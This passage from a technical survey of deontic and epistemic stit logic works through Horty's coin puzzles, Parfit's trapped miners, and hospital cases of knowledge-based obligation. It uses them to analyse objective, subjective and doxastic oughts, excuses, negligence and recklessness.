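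An agent may also fail to know [a]V for reasons that have nothing to do with the law. Suppose that V holds exactly when somebody has been infected, and that the unsure passenger is a judge who knows this rule by heart. If he is in fact infected and sits beside somebody, he ensures V without knowing it, because for all he knows he is healthy. KOK then fails for him while OK holds, so he can plead ignorance of the law even though he knows it. Ramírez Abarca's formulas avoid this by placing the knowledge operator in front of the "ought". In his versions of the purposeful and knowing grades, the agent must know, whichever action it chooses, that it ought to avoid the outcome. The judge meets this condition, but the tourist now escapes both grades, so the maxim fails in the case where courts would most want to apply it.

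### The violation constant

Broersen states that O and OK obey the standard deontic logic KD, but his definitions do not guarantee its characteristic axiom D, which excludes an obligation to ensure φ alongside an obligation to ensure ¬φ. If O[a]φ and O[a]¬φ both hold, every action must ensure V, because no action can ensure both φ and ¬φ. The two obligations together are therefore equivalent to □[a]V, meaning that every action is a violation, and the models allow moments where this holds. Adding the axiom ◇¬[a]V would exclude such moments by requiring that the agent always has some action that does not guarantee a violation.

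That axiom is a substantive claim about rules. Suppose the carriage is so full that every free place is beside somebody, and the unsure passenger cannot get off. He has no choice that he knows to be safe, so if the reckless obligation OK[a]φ is in force, all his choices are violations. With the new axiom, the obligation cannot be in force in that carriage. The axiom is a form of "ought implies can", which Broersen mentions as a possible addition.

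The weaker obligations have a separate problem that the axiom does not solve. In the same carriage, the passenger can neither knowingly infect anybody nor knowingly keep everybody healthy. Since he cannot trigger a violation of either OK″[a]φ or OK″[a]¬φ, both obligations hold, even if V is true nowhere. He has one obligation to spare his neighbours and another to infect them. Broersen's claim that O′, OK′ and OK″ satisfy the axiom D is therefore also mistaken. The conflict does little harm as long as one reads these formulas as conditions for a breach and not as guidance on how to act.

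The formulas also use the same V for everybody. Suppose the railway company has broken a safety rule and can no longer put this right, so V will hold at the next moment whatever anyone does. Then every action of every passenger ensures V, and by definition every passenger is under every obligation that the formulas can express. Broersen suggested a separate constant for each agent or group as future work, and the example shows that separate constants are needed to attribute fault in a shared setting.

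Even with a constant for each agent, someone still has to decide at which moments V holds. For the passenger, one can copy this from a statute. Without a statute, one can use Horty's ranking by value instead, but then the best action may depend on a fact the agent does not know.

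## The hidden coin: what an agent ought to do when it does not know the facts

A dealer lays a coin on a table, heads up or tails up, and covers it with a cup before Ada can see it. She can bet on heads, bet on tails or refrain. A correct bet pays 10 euros and a wrong bet pays nothing. Horty made three puzzles out of this game by setting the payment for refraining at 5 euros, 10 euros or nothing.

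| Ada's action | Coin lies heads up | Coin lies tails up |
|---|---|---|
| bets heads | 10 | 0 |
| bets tails | 0 | 10 |
| refrains | 5, 10 or 0, depending on the puzzle | the same |

Most people would find Ada easy to advise. If refraining pays 5, she can reasonably bet or stay out. If it pays 10, she should refrain, because she gets the top prize without any risk. If it pays nothing, she may as well bet, though nobody could demand that she win. Simply adding a knowledge operator to Horty's ranking of actions by value does not produce this advice.

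### Best given the facts

Horty ranks one set of histories as at least as good as another if its worst history is worth at least as much as the other's best. This test is too crude when several agents choose at once. In an example from Ramírez Abarca, two gamblers each lay down a coin at the same time. The house pays 10 if both show heads, 5 if only the first gambler does, 9 if only the second does, and 4 if neither does. The first gambler gets 10 or 5 for heads and 9 or 4 for tails, so the test ranks neither action as at least as good as the other. Yet he gets one more for heads whatever the second gambler does. Horty therefore compares actions separately against each combination of the other agents' choices, which decision theorists call sure-thing reasoning. One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good against every such combination and the reverse is not true.

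An action is *optimal* if no other action open to the agent dominates it. The *objective ought*, written ⊙φ, is true when φ holds on every history in every optimal action. (Horty gives a longer clause for agents with infinitely many actions, who may have no optimal one.) Effects appear at the moment of choice, whereas in Broersen's logic they appear at the next moment. Unlike obligations defined by a violation constant, objective oughts cannot conflict, because no optimal action ensures both φ and ¬φ.

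When Ada chooses, the coin is already heads up or tails up, so she is at either a heads moment or a tails moment. At either moment, each action has only one outcome, so ranking the actions means comparing the numbers in one column of the table. Let g stand for "Ada gambles" and w for "Ada bets correctly".

- **Refraining pays 5.** Betting heads is the only optimal action at the heads moment, and betting tails is the only one at the tails moment. Both are gambles, so ⊙g is true wherever Ada might be, and so is Kₐ⊙g. She knows that she ought to gamble, although a bet may leave her with nothing.
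- **Refraining pays 10.** Refraining is optimal at both moments, but so is the correct bet. Not every optimal action avoids gambling, so ⊙¬g is false at both moments, and Ada cannot know that she ought to refrain.
- **Refraining pays nothing.** The correct bet is the only optimal action at each moment, so Kₐ⊙w is true and Ada knows that she ought to win. But she cannot knowingly win: ◇Kₐ[a]w is false. She has a known duty and no idea how to fulfil it.

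*Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types* (Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, 2018) gives a version of the puzzle about a payment of 10 in which Ada can only bet heads or refrain. If the coin is tails up, refraining is her only optimal action, so she has a duty to refrain. But she doesn't know this, because she would have no such duty if the coin were heads up.

The coin game has a less artificial counterpart in a well-known problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Ten miners are trapped together in one of two shafts, and the rescuers do not know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers can block one shaft or neither. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten miners, blocking the wrong one kills them all, and blocking neither kills one. It seems obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither. But if the miners are in shaft A, the rescuers ought to block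 A, and if they are in shaft B, the rescuers ought to block B. So the rescuers ought to block one of the two. Ramírez Abarca points out that this has the same structure as the coin game with a payoff of 9 for refraining. The objective ought gives the alarming result that the rescuers know they ought to block a shaft. Most philosophers who have worked on the problem restrict reasoning by cases. Ramírez Abarca instead holds that "ought" has two senses in the argument.

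Changing the timing of the coin game supports this diagnosis. Suppose that the dealer puts the coin down at the same instant as Ada bets. There is now only one moment, and Horty compares her actions against each of the dealer's two possible choices. If refraining pays 5, no action dominates another, so she has no duty to gamble. If refraining pays 10, it dominates both bets, so she ought to refrain. If it pays nothing, both bets dominate refraining but neither guarantees a win, so she ought to gamble but has no duty to win. The objective ought now gives the common-sense advice without any change to its definition. Ada's payoffs and information are the same in both games, which differ only in whether the coin is already down when she bets. The puzzles therefore arise because a fact is already settled and Ada does not know it.

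### Labels for actions

Horty and Pacuit approached the problem through ability. Whether the coin is covered or visible, one of Ada's bets will win, so ◇[a]w is true, but she knows how to win only when she sees the coin. If uncertainty holds between moments, neither of the obvious formulas for knowing how to win captures this difference. Kₐ◇[a]w is true in both cases, since Ada always knows that some bet would win. ◇Kₐ[a]w is false in both, even when she sees the coin, for the same reason that Kim, under such uncertainty, could not knowingly shut the cleaner in.

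Their action types solve this. Both of Ada's heads bets get the label "bet heads", and the same labels must be available at moments that an agent cannot tell apart. A new operator, [a kstit]φ, means that agent a knowingly brings about φ through an action of such a type. Knowing how to win then becomes ◇[a kstit]w, which is true when Ada sees the coin and false when she does not.

Horty's *Epistemic Oughts in Stit Semantics* (2019) moved the ranking from cells to labels. One type of action is at least as good as another if, at every moment the agent cannot rule out, the cell with the first label is at least as good as the cell with the second. The agent has an epistemic ought to see to φ if every optimal type guarantees φ at all those moments. Applied to the coin, this means comparing whole rows of the table instead of entries in one column:

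- If refraining pays 5, the rows are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (5, 5). Each is better than the others somewhere and worse somewhere else, so all three types are optimal and Ada has no duty to gamble.
- If refraining pays 10, its row is (10, 10), which is at least as good as both bets everywhere and better somewhere. Refraining is the only optimal type, so Ada ought to refrain, and she knows it.
- If refraining pays nothing, its row is (0, 0) and both bets dominate it. The two bets are optimal but either may lose, so Ada has no duty to win.

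All three answers match the advice at the start, but the approach faces objections. Because uncertainty is between moments, Kₐ still covers only what is already settled. The new operator gives agents too much knowledge, since under it they always know which type of action they are performing. The model therefore has no natural way to represent someone who flips one of two switches in the dark and cannot tell which. Horty's ranking of types also uses the crude test without sure-thing reasoning, so it does not prefer heads to tails in the game with two gamblers. This looks easy to fix by comparing the labelled cells separately against each combination of the other agents' choices.

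Broersen and Ramírez Abarca also objected that no formula could express the requirement that indistinguishable moments offer the same types, since the language has no names for types. *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen 2019) softened this to the claim that expressing the requirement would take infinitely many axioms. Both men later co-wrote the paper by Duijf and colleagues, which found that a single schema expresses it, ◇[a kstit]φ → Kₐ◇[a]φ, so this part of the objection fails. The schema means that if Ada could knowingly win by some type of action, then she knows that some action available to her wins. According to Ramírez Abarca, it was still an open problem in 2023 whether Horty's full logic of epistemic oughts has a complete set of axioms.

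### Clusters instead of labels

Broersen and Ramírez Abarca's alternative keeps the ordinary operators and changes Ada's information sets. When she bets heads, she knows that she is betting heads but not how the coin lies. Her six indices therefore form three pairs, one each for betting heads, betting tails and refraining.

These pairs serve the same purpose as the labels. Let L be an action open to the agent at its actual moment m, and let m′ be another moment the agent cannot rule out. The *epistemic cluster* of L at m′ is the set of histories through m′ that the agent cannot tell apart from some history in L. For example, the cluster of betting heads at the tails moment is the history on which Ada bets heads and loses. An action L′ is *subjectively* at least as good as L if, at every moment the agent cannot rule out, the cluster of L′ is at least as good as the cluster of L. The full definition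 makes this comparison separately for each combination of the other agents' choices, so it includes sure-thing reasoning. An action is subjectively optimal if no other is subjectively better. The *subjective ought*, written ⊙ˢφ, is true when φ holds throughout all the clusters of every subjectively optimal action.

In the coin example, an action's clusters are the two entries in its row of the table, so the arithmetic is the same as with labels.

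| Refraining pays | Objectively optimal | Objective ought | Subjectively optimal | Subjective ought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | the correct bet | to gamble and to win | all three actions | neither to gamble nor to refrain |
| 10 | the correct bet and refraining | neither to gamble nor to refrain | refraining | to refrain |
| 0 | the correct bet | to gamble and to win | both bets | to gamble, but not to win |

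The 2019 paper counts refraining as one of the subjectively optimal actions when refraining pays nothing. This is a mistake by the paper's own definition, because betting heads is better than refraining at the heads moment and no worse at the tails moment. Ramírez Abarca's thesis correctly leaves refraining out and concludes that Ada subjectively ought to gamble, a duty she would not have if refraining were also optimal.

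Only the extreme payoffs for refraining create a subjective duty. If refraining pays 1 cent or 9.99 euros, Ada's three actions are all subjectively optimal, as they are when it pays 5 euros, so she may take any of them. Dominance depends on which of two outcomes is better, not on how much better it is or how likely either is.

The models must also satisfy the own-action and uniformity conditions, whose axioms are now Kₐφ → [a]φ and ◇Kₐφ → Kₐ◇φ. The uniformity condition rules out models in which Ada could learn how the coin lies just by betting heads. This would happen if she could tell the heads moment from the tails moment whenever she bet heads, but not when she refrained.

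The ranking also depends on uniformity. Without it, betting heads might have an empty cluster at the tails moment. Every comparison with an empty set is trivially true, so the tails moment would not count against betting heads, and the bet would rank above refraining because it pays 10 euros at the heads moment.

### A duty one can knowingly fulfil

Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can" has two versions here. The objective version, ⊙φ → ◇[a]φ, holds under Horty's ranking, but it is little help to Ada when she ought to win and cannot see the coin. Under the subjective version, ⊙ˢφ → ◇Kₐ[a]φ, an agent ought to ensure φ only if she could do so *knowingly*.

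The proof is short when the agent has finitely many actions, because at least one of them, L, is then subjectively optimal. If ⊙ˢφ is true, φ holds throughout the clusters of L. By the definition of a cluster, these contain every index that the agent cannot tell apart from a history in L. If the agent performs L, it therefore knows φ, and by the own-action condition it knowingly sees to φ.

A second advantage of subjective duties is that the agent always knows about them. The axiom ⊙ˢφ → Kₐ□⊙ˢφ means that an agent with a subjective duty knows it has that duty, whichever action it chooses. Likewise, an agent without a particular subjective duty knows that it lacks it. Objective duties are also settled whichever action the agent chooses, but the agent may not know them. For example, at the heads moment with 5 for refraining, Ada objectively ought to bet heads but does not know it.

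The two oughts also allow different empty duties. At the heads moment, Ada objectively ought to see to it that the coin lies heads up, because that is settled. Subjectively, she has such duties only about what she knows to be settled, such as that there is a coin under the cup, by the axiom Kₐ□φ → ⊙ˢφ. These duties are harmless because nobody can breach them.

Neither the objective nor the subjective ought implies the other. When refraining pays 10, Ada subjectively ought to refrain but has no objective duty to do so. When refraining pays nothing, she objectively ought to win but has no subjective duty to do so. But the two oughts cannot conflict, since ⊙ˢ¬φ is false whenever ⊙φ is true. If an objectively optimal action is not subjectively optimal, some subjectively optimal action does at least as well at every moment the agent cannot rule out. Those moments include the actual one, so the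 second action is also objectively optimal. Some action is therefore always optimal in both senses. If ⊙φ and ⊙ˢ¬φ were both true, that action would ensure both φ and ¬φ, which is impossible.

In the intended models, each history has a single value and the objective and subjective oughts never clash. This complicates the search for axioms. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen proved their 2019 system complete for models in which each history has two values, one for ranking actions objectively and one for ranking them subjectively. They added the second value to make the proof work and had no philosophical reason for it. Because the two values can differ, the two oughts can clash in these models. The system therefore cannot prove that they never clash, so it is incomplete for the intended models. One can add the missing principle as an axiom, but whether the result is complete is an open problem.

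More has been proved about the separate logics. Yuko Murakami proved in 2004 that the logic of the objective ought is complete and decidable. Ramírez Abarca proved completeness for the logic of the subjective ought with single values. He and Broersen wanted proof systems partly for machine ethics. Other researchers in that field had already encoded Murakami's axioms in Athena, an interactive theorem prover, to check the ethical reasoning of robots. For that purpose the subjective logic alone may be enough, because a robot can act only on what it knows.

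### Whether action types are dispensable

The labels and the clusters give the same answers about the coin because Horty's model of the coin game can be turned into the one with pairs, using the method by which Duijf and colleagues cut Rosa's six indices to three. They proved that Kₐ[a]φ is true in the new model exactly where [a kstit]φ was true in the old one. The old Kₐφ becomes Kₐ□φ, which is what the agent knows before it chooses. In the new model, the formula ◇Kₐ[a]w, which Horty and Pacuit had rejected as a formula for knowing how to win, distinguishes the covered coin from the visible one.

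Ramírez Abarca extended the result to obligations. If Horty's epistemic ought is true in a model with types, the subjective ought is true in the transformed model, provided that the subjective ought omits sure-thing reasoning, as Horty's does. His extension covers only models in which agents have finitely many actions, because Horty defined his ought only for those.

The coin puzzles show that a model has to record which of an agent's possible actions look the same to the agent. There are at least two ways to record this, so the puzzles do not show that a logic of knowledge and obligation needs action types. Horty and Pacuit's argument for action types depended on their decision to place uncertainty between moments.

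The result doesn't show that types are unnecessary, however. The transformation builds the information sets from the labels, so someone must first recognise that Ada's two heads bets are the same kind of action. Duijf and colleagues object that a label explains nothing unless one can say why two actions deserve the same one. That is fair, but the same question arises about information sets, and a modeller who pairs the two heads bets would normally answer it by pointing out that both are bets on heads. Labels may even be more practical for describing a real system, because the button a person pressed or the output a machine produced is easier to observe than a relation between complete histories.

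The simulation also does not work in the other direction as it stands. Duijf and colleagues left open whether every model that satisfies the own-action and uniformity conditions has a counterpart with types. The switches in the dark are one obstacle, because under the own-action condition an agent may be unable to tell apart two of its own actions at the same moment, whereas agents in a model with types always know which type they are performing.

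### Which ought a person must breach to deserve blame

Ramírez Abarca separated the two oughts to account for excuses. He starts from the common view that people deserve blame only if they failed in some obligation, and argues that they have an excuse if they could not have knowingly met it. A doctor ought to stop a patient's bleeding, but if she does not know how, she has an excuse for failing. She lacks *practical* knowledge, which is knowledge of how to bring something about. In 2006, Eric Pacuit, Rohit Parikh and Eva Cogan had studied a different effect of knowledge, in which learning a fact creates a duty, as when a doctor finds out that somebody is bleeding.

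On this view, blame is fair only if a person has breached the subjective ought. Suppose that refraining pays nothing, and that Ada bets heads and loses. She has breached her objective duty to win, but blaming her would be strict liability, because she could not have worked out from what she knew which bet to place. If she refuses to bet at all, she lacks that excuse, because she breaches a subjective duty that she knew about and could have fulfilled.

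An agent can also breach the subjective ought without a bad result. If refraining pays 10 euros and Ada bets heads on a coin that lies heads up, she gets 10 euros, the best result available, and does nothing objectively wrong. But she risked money she could have had for certain. Her position is like that of the healthy train passenger who sat beside somebody without knowing whether he himself was infected. Whether such luck should protect her from blame depends on whether the rule forbids the risk or the harm. Ramírez Abarca later built several levels of blame from the possible combinations of the two oughts.

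The test works well for some of the storekeepers and badly for others. Suppose, as before, that it is better to leave the cold store open if the cleaner is inside and better to lock it if he is not. Kim knows that he is inside, so she has both an objective and a subjective duty to leave the door open, and she breaches both. Rosa, Neil and Stella all breach the objective duty, but for all they know the room is empty, in which case locking is best. Each option is better at one of the two moments they cannot tell apart, so none of them has a subjective duty to leave the door open. That is the right result for Stella, who searched the room, but the wrong one for Rosa, who thought of the cleaner and locked the door anyway.

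Even if Rosa can look inside before locking, she still has no subjective duty to look. Looking is far better than locking at once if the cleaner is there, but if the room is empty it delays her by a minute, so it does not dominate locking. If looking had no drawback at all, it would dominate and she would have to look, but no court would make her duty depend on a minute's delay.

The same defect is clearer in the rescuers' problem. Objectively, they ought to block a shaft, and since the objective and subjective oughts can never require opposite things, the subjective ought cannot require them to block neither. It only permits this, and it also permits blocking one shaft and risking all ten lives. Ramírez Abarca's distinction therefore removes the contradiction but does not recover the advice to block neither, which made the problem convincing. If the miners are equally likely to be in either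 shaft, blocking one saves five on average and blocking neither saves nine. Ranking the actions by these averages requires probabilities, and *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) uses such a ranking to define a third, doxastic ought. Rosa's excuse also depends on how likely it was that the cleaner was still inside, and a ranking by dominance cannot take that probability into account.

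## Four hospital cases: when ignorance excuses and when it is negligence

*The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006) includes three cases about what medical staff know. In the first, Uma is a physician whose neighbour Sam is ill. Nobody has told her, so she does not treat him, and few people would blame her. In the second, Mary is having a heart attack in a bed at St. Gibson's hospital, and nobody there has noticed. The hospital cannot plead ignorance, because it ought to have known. In the third, Uma is about to inject a patient with a drug, and only a nurse, Rebecca, knows that the patient is allergic to it. The paper's logic works well for Sam's illness, needs an extension for the allergy and does not cover Mary's heart attack.

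### A duty that begins with a message

Pacuit and colleagues represent the world as a sequence of events, one for each tick of a shared clock, and call a complete sequence a *global history*. An agent's *local history* is the same sequence with a blank tick in place of each event the agent did not see. Two global histories look the same to an agent at time t if they give it the same local history up to t. The agent knows φ at t if φ is true at t on every global history that looks the same to it as the actual one. "Looks the same" is an equivalence relation, so knowledge again obeys the S5 principles.

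Sam's daughter Ann sees him vomit (event v). She can tell Uma (m), and Uma can treat him or offer to (r). Uma did not see v, but she would observe m. Ann never lies, so every global history that contains m has v before it. So if Ann tells her, Uma can rule out all the histories on which Sam is well, and she knows that v happened.

Each complete history has a value. Offering to treat a healthy man embarrasses the doctor, which costs a point.

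| | Uma treats Sam | Uma does not |
|---|---|---|
| Sam is ill | 1 | 0 |
| Sam is well | 1 | 2 |

An action is *good* at a given time if all the best histories still open include it. G(r) means that treating Sam is good. Uma has a *knowledge-based obligation* to treat him, written KᵤG(r), if she knows that G(r) is true. Before Ann speaks, G(r) is true, but KᵤG(r) is false because Uma cannot rule out that Sam is well. If he were well, the best histories would be those in which she leaves him alone. After Ann speaks, KᵤG(r) is true.

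Under these values, treatment has a value of 1 whenever it happens, but the paper's calculation gives immediate treatment a higher value than delayed treatment. One must either add a penalty for delay or take the duty to be that Uma treats Sam at some point, which the authors allow as a reading of "perform".

Some philosophers would object that Uma had the duty all along. Alvarez and Littlejohn (2017, *When Ignorance is No Excuse*) hold that ignorance can excuse someone for breaching an obligation but cannot remove the obligation. If you put arsenic in a guest's tea because you took it for sugar, you did something wrong but have an excellent excuse. The logic can accommodate this view, because Pacuit and colleagues gloss G(r) as a "non-informational obligation", so one can call G(r) the duty and ¬KᵤG(r) the excuse.

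Alvarez and Littlejohn also argue that only ignorance of fact excuses in this way. Their example of moral ignorance is Ayn, an employer who knows what she demands of her workers and how they suffer but does not see that it is wrong. The logic cannot represent Ayn's ignorance because it assumes that all agents know the values of all histories. If Uma knows that Sam is ill and that she can treat him, it follows that she knows she ought to.

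Ann has a duty too. She knows that Sam is ill, that Uma treats him in every best history, and that Uma will not treat him unless Ann tells her. So KₐG(m) is true, and Ann ought to send the message that gives Uma her duty. Ann's duty depends on Uma doing hers once she has it. If Ann had good reason to think that Uma would ignore the message, she would have no duty to send it.

The authors therefore assume *common knowledge of ethicality*, meaning that everyone's own preferences match the values of the histories, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. To build this in, they leave out all histories on which Uma knows about the illness and does nothing. They also want Uma to know that Ann sends a message if and only if Sam is ill. This is too strong, because Uma would then wrongly infer from Ann's silence that Sam was well. She needs to know only that if Ann sends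 a message, Sam is ill.

The assumption matters for a second reason, which the paper does not discuss. An action counts as good if the best histories include it, however badly it might turn out in others. The definition therefore allows us to infer a duty to lock the door from a best history on which the guard frees the cleaner unhurt. Horty's ranking blocks this inference, which is safe only if everyone else can be relied on to do their part.

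### The nurse who knows about the allergy

An agent can gain a knowledge-based obligation by learning something, but can't lose it until she has fulfilled it. KᵤG(r) requires treatment to be good on every history Uma considers possible. Learning removes some of these histories, so whatever was true on all of them is still true on the rest.

This causes a problem for Rebecca's case, because Uma ought to inject the usual drug, which has the better track record, until Rebecca speaks, and a different one afterwards. Pacuit and colleagues deal with this by ranking histories by plausibility. Histories on which the patient has no allergy lie in an inner sphere, and the others lie further out. Uma *justifiably believes* φ, written Bᵤφ, if φ is true on all the most plausible histories that fit what she has seen. Unlike knowledge, such a belief may be false. BᵤG(a) is a *default obligation* to do a.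 When Rebecca mentions the allergy, she eliminates the whole inner sphere, so Uma falls back on the next one, where a different drug is best. Rebecca knows that Uma has a default obligation to inject the wrong drug, so Rebecca has an obligation to tell her about the allergy.

*From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale 2026) uses averages instead of spheres to model how duties change. Its deontic action model logic scores each possible world by its desirability. An agent ought to take the action whose outcomes have the highest average score across the worlds the agent cannot tell apart, which are treated as equally likely. In Cignarale's version of the story, the usual drug almost always works but is useless if the patient has the allergy, while the alternative works in 40% of patients, allergic or not. The physician doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so she ought to give the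 usual drug, which scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50 against the alternative's 40. Once the nurse tells her that the patient is allergic, the usual drug scores 0 and the alternative still scores 40, so she ought to give the alternative. By the same method, Parfit's rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

Treating the possibilities as equally likely is a severe restriction. It fixes the probability of an allergy at 50%, whereas the usual drug would be the better choice unless that probability exceeded 60%. Cignarale leaves explicit probabilities to future work.

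The nurse's duty to speak is also weaker than it looks. When she decides whether to speak, she knows that the patient is allergic but not which drug the physician will give. By Cignarale's definitions, her average is (0 + 40)/2 = 20 whether she speaks or keeps quiet, so both actions are best and she ought to do one or the other. The formula favours speaking only because it also requires the physician to end up knowing about the allergy. The duty follows from the values only if we again make the ethicality assumption, that the physician will then do as she ought, in which case speaking scores 40 and silence 0.

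One of Cignarale's axioms also needs correcting. For any action α that the agent can perform, it makes "the agent ought to do α, with the result that ¬φ" equivalent to the negation of "the agent ought to do α, with the result that φ". The equivalence fails when α is not among the best actions, because both obligations are then false. Taken literally, the axiom implies that the rescuers ought to block shaft A with a contradiction as the result. Adding the condition that α is one of the best actions repairs it.

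### The hospital that does not look

Suppose that St. Gibson's switches off its heart monitors at night to save money. Nobody then knows about Mary's heart attack, so nobody has a knowledge-based obligation to treat her. Uma acquired a duty when Ann spoke to her, but the hospital avoids such duties by keeping from its staff the information that would create them.

Pacuit and colleagues recognise that the hospital falls outside their logic. They suggest that the hospital must set up procedures which guarantee that, at every moment, some physician knows whom she ought to treat. Since staff may not share the hospital's values, it also needs rewards and punishments that make them behave as if they did. In their conclusion they treat this as a design problem and ask whether one can program a set of agents so that, if each does what it knows it ought to do, one of the best histories results.

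Their discussion of the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964 shows why procedures are necessary. In the account they use, at least 38 neighbours saw or heard part of the attack, and some 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. Each neighbour knew that *somebody* called in all the best histories, but did not know that he himself did, so by the definition none of them had even a default obligation to call. On a ward where nurses are not assigned patients, each nurse could reason the same way.

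### Why every harm becomes a known risk

The hospital was unaware of the heart attack, and Neil, the careless storekeeper, was unaware of the cleaner. Rosa thought of the danger and carried on. With S5 knowledge, asking whether the agent knew that it might be doing harm cannot separate the hospital and Neil from Rosa.

Let d stand for "the patient dies", and let agent *a* see to it that d. Then:

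1. Kₐ¬[a]d → ¬[a]d, because whatever an agent knows is true.
2. [a]d → ¬Kₐ¬[a]d, which is line 1 turned round. If the agent is killing the patient, it cannot know that it is not.
3. ¬Kₐ¬[a]d → Kₐ¬Kₐ¬[a]d, because in S5 an agent that does not know something knows that it does not know it.
4. [a]d → Kₐ¬Kₐ¬[a]d, from lines 2 and 3.

Line 4 means that an agent that kills a patient knows that, for all it knows, it is killing a patient. The actual index always belongs to the agent's information set, and the agent has the same information set at every index in it. So at every index the agent considers possible, its information set includes the actual one, where the patient is killed.

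Suppose we define recklessness as causing a death without knowing it but knowing that one might be causing it, and negligence as causing a death without knowing even that one might be. Line 4 makes the definition of negligence contradictory, so everyone who kills unknowingly is reckless. The same proof works for any true proposition, so an S5 agent is aware of every actual danger as a possibility and is never merely inadvertent.

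Giving up the third S5 principle blocks the proof. Consider a model with two indices, where the cleaner is inside at the first and the room is empty at the second. At the first index, Neil considers both indices possible, but at the second he considers only the second possible. So at the first index he cannot rule out that the cleaner is inside, but he doesn't know this, because he considers it possible that he knows the room is empty. This is a fair model of someone who takes something for granted, but it fits Stella, who searched the room, as well as it fits Neil. The stit logics described so far also rule it out, because they all assume equivalence relations.

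Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo (2025), in *Ignorance as an excuse, formally*, abandon S5. They start from the philosopher Rik Peels's view that ignorance of a truth excuses fully if one believes the opposite (*disbelieving* ignorance) or has never considered the matter (*deep* ignorance), but only partly if one has considered it and suspended judgment. Peels's example is a father who gives his daughter a piece of chocolate that a maniac has poisoned. The father is blameless if he had no indication of this, but reckless if he had heard on the news that somebody was poisoning chocolate in the neighbourhood and noticed that the bar was open.

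Their formula Iφ means that the agent is excusably ignorant of φ. It is true if φ is true and the agent considers no *other* world where φ is true. Leaving out the actual world avoids the collapse, because the truth of φ no longer implies that the agent has considered it. A third truth value, neither true nor false, covers propositions that never crossed the agent's mind. In the first version, the father's ignorance satisfies I. Hearing the news adds a world where the bar is poisoned, so I fails.

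The logic therefore separates recklessness from inadvertence, which S5 cannot do. But Neil never considered the cleaner, so by the formula his ignorance is as good an excuse as the innocent father's. The logic is meant to represent moral excuses, not legal fault, and any ignorance it represents is assumed to meet Peels's conditions for an excuse. Negligence requires a formula that picks out ignorance the agent should have avoided.

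### The anaesthetist and the faulty chart

Probability offers another way to avoid the collapse. Even if everyone who kills has a fatal index in their information set, they may consider that index very unlikely. The fourth hospital case, which Ramírez Abarca and Broersen took from the 1982 film *The Verdict*, depends on this. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless he has had an empty stomach for at least eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before admission, but his chart gives the wrong figure. The anaesthetist trusts the chart and gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies.

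Before she acts, she can't distinguish the moment where the patient has fasted from the one where he has eaten. Successful anaesthesia has value 1, death has value −1, and withholding the anaesthetic has value 0 in either case.

Each agent has a function μₐ(A | B), the probability it assigns to A supposing B. Its beliefs at an index are the probabilities it assigns given its information set there. Bₐφ, "the agent fully believes φ", is true if φ has probability 1 given that set. An actual index can have probability 0, so full beliefs may be false. Conditional belief, written Bₐ^ψ φ, means that the agent would fully believe φ if it learned that ψ. Conditional probability is basic, rather than defined by division, so that an agent can still have sensible beliefs after learning something to which it gave probability 0.

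An action's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given what the agent would know while performing that action. The *doxastic ought*, written ⊙ᴮφ, is true if every action with the highest expected value brings φ about at all the moments the agent cannot rule out. Like the subjective ought, it covers only what the agent could knowingly do, and the agent always knows whether they have such a duty.

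The anaesthetist in the paper believes with probability 0.9 that the patient has fasted and 0.1 that he has eaten. Giving the anaesthetic therefore has an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and withholding it has an expected value of 0. Objectively, she ought to withhold it, because he has eaten. Subjectively, she has no duty either way, because neither action dominates the other. Her excuse, in formal terms, is that she doxastically ought to give it and knows this.

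The paper also proposes a formula for the misleading chart: if the anaesthetist had learned that the patient had fasted, she would have fully believed that he had fasted and that she objectively ought to give the anaesthetic. This is true of her, but it would be equally true of an anaesthetist who had never seen a chart, or who was almost sure that the patient had eaten, because anyone who considers it possible that the patient has fasted would believe it after learning it. The nine-to-one odds, not this formula, represent the chart in the model.

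Now suppose the anaesthetist knows that 99% of patients whose charts show an empty stomach have fasted. Giving the anaesthetic is then worth 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. If only 80% have fasted, it is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The paper's values imply that she ought to give it in both cases, and whenever the patient is more likely than not to have fasted. That is absurd advice for a drug that may kill him, and it follows because the values make a death only as bad as a successful anaesthesia is good. The table gives the expected value of the anaesthetic when death is counted as worse than that.

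| Value of death | 99% of such patients have fasted | 80% have fasted |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| −10 | 0.89 | −1.2 |
| −100 | −0.01 | −19.2 |

Withholding is worth 0, so she ought to withhold whenever operating is worth less than 0. With the 80% chart, that happens once a death is more than 4 times as bad as a success is good, and with the 99% chart, once it is more than 99 times as bad. If the patient would die without the operation, withholding would be worth far less than 0 and these limits would rise.

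Ramírez Abarca and Broersen describe a variant in which the definition makes the subjective and doxastic oughts conflict. Giving the anaesthetic is worth 2 and withholding it is worth 1 if the patient has fasted, and both are worth 0 if he has eaten. Giving it dominates, so she subjectively ought to give it, but they choose probabilities on which she doxastically ought to withhold it. This can happen only if the probability that he has fasted depends on what she does, so that her choice counts as evidence about his last meal. The two oughts no longer conflict here if the probabilities of past facts must be the same whichever action she takes.

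### What makes a risk substantial

The language of the doxastic logic can express only full belief, but its models already contain the probabilities. We can therefore add formulas such as Pₐ(φ) ≥ t, meaning that the agent gives φ a probability of at least t given its information set. With g for "she gives the anaesthetic", recklessness becomes

[a]d ∧ Pₐ([a]d) ≥ t ∧ ⊙ᴮ¬g.

The doctor is reckless if she kills the patient, she assigned this a probability of at least t, and by her own beliefs she ought not to have given the anaesthetic. The second condition represents the Model Penal Code's "substantial" risk and the third its "unjustifiable" risk. Suppose t is 5% and a death is worth −10. With the 80% chart, the risk is 20% and she ought to withhold the anaesthetic, so she is reckless if she gives it and the patient dies. With the 99% chart she is not. A risk can also meet only one of these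 two conditions. If a death is worth only −1, the 80% chart still leaves a substantial risk, but it is justified. If a death is worth −100, the 99% chart leaves an unjustified risk that is below the threshold.

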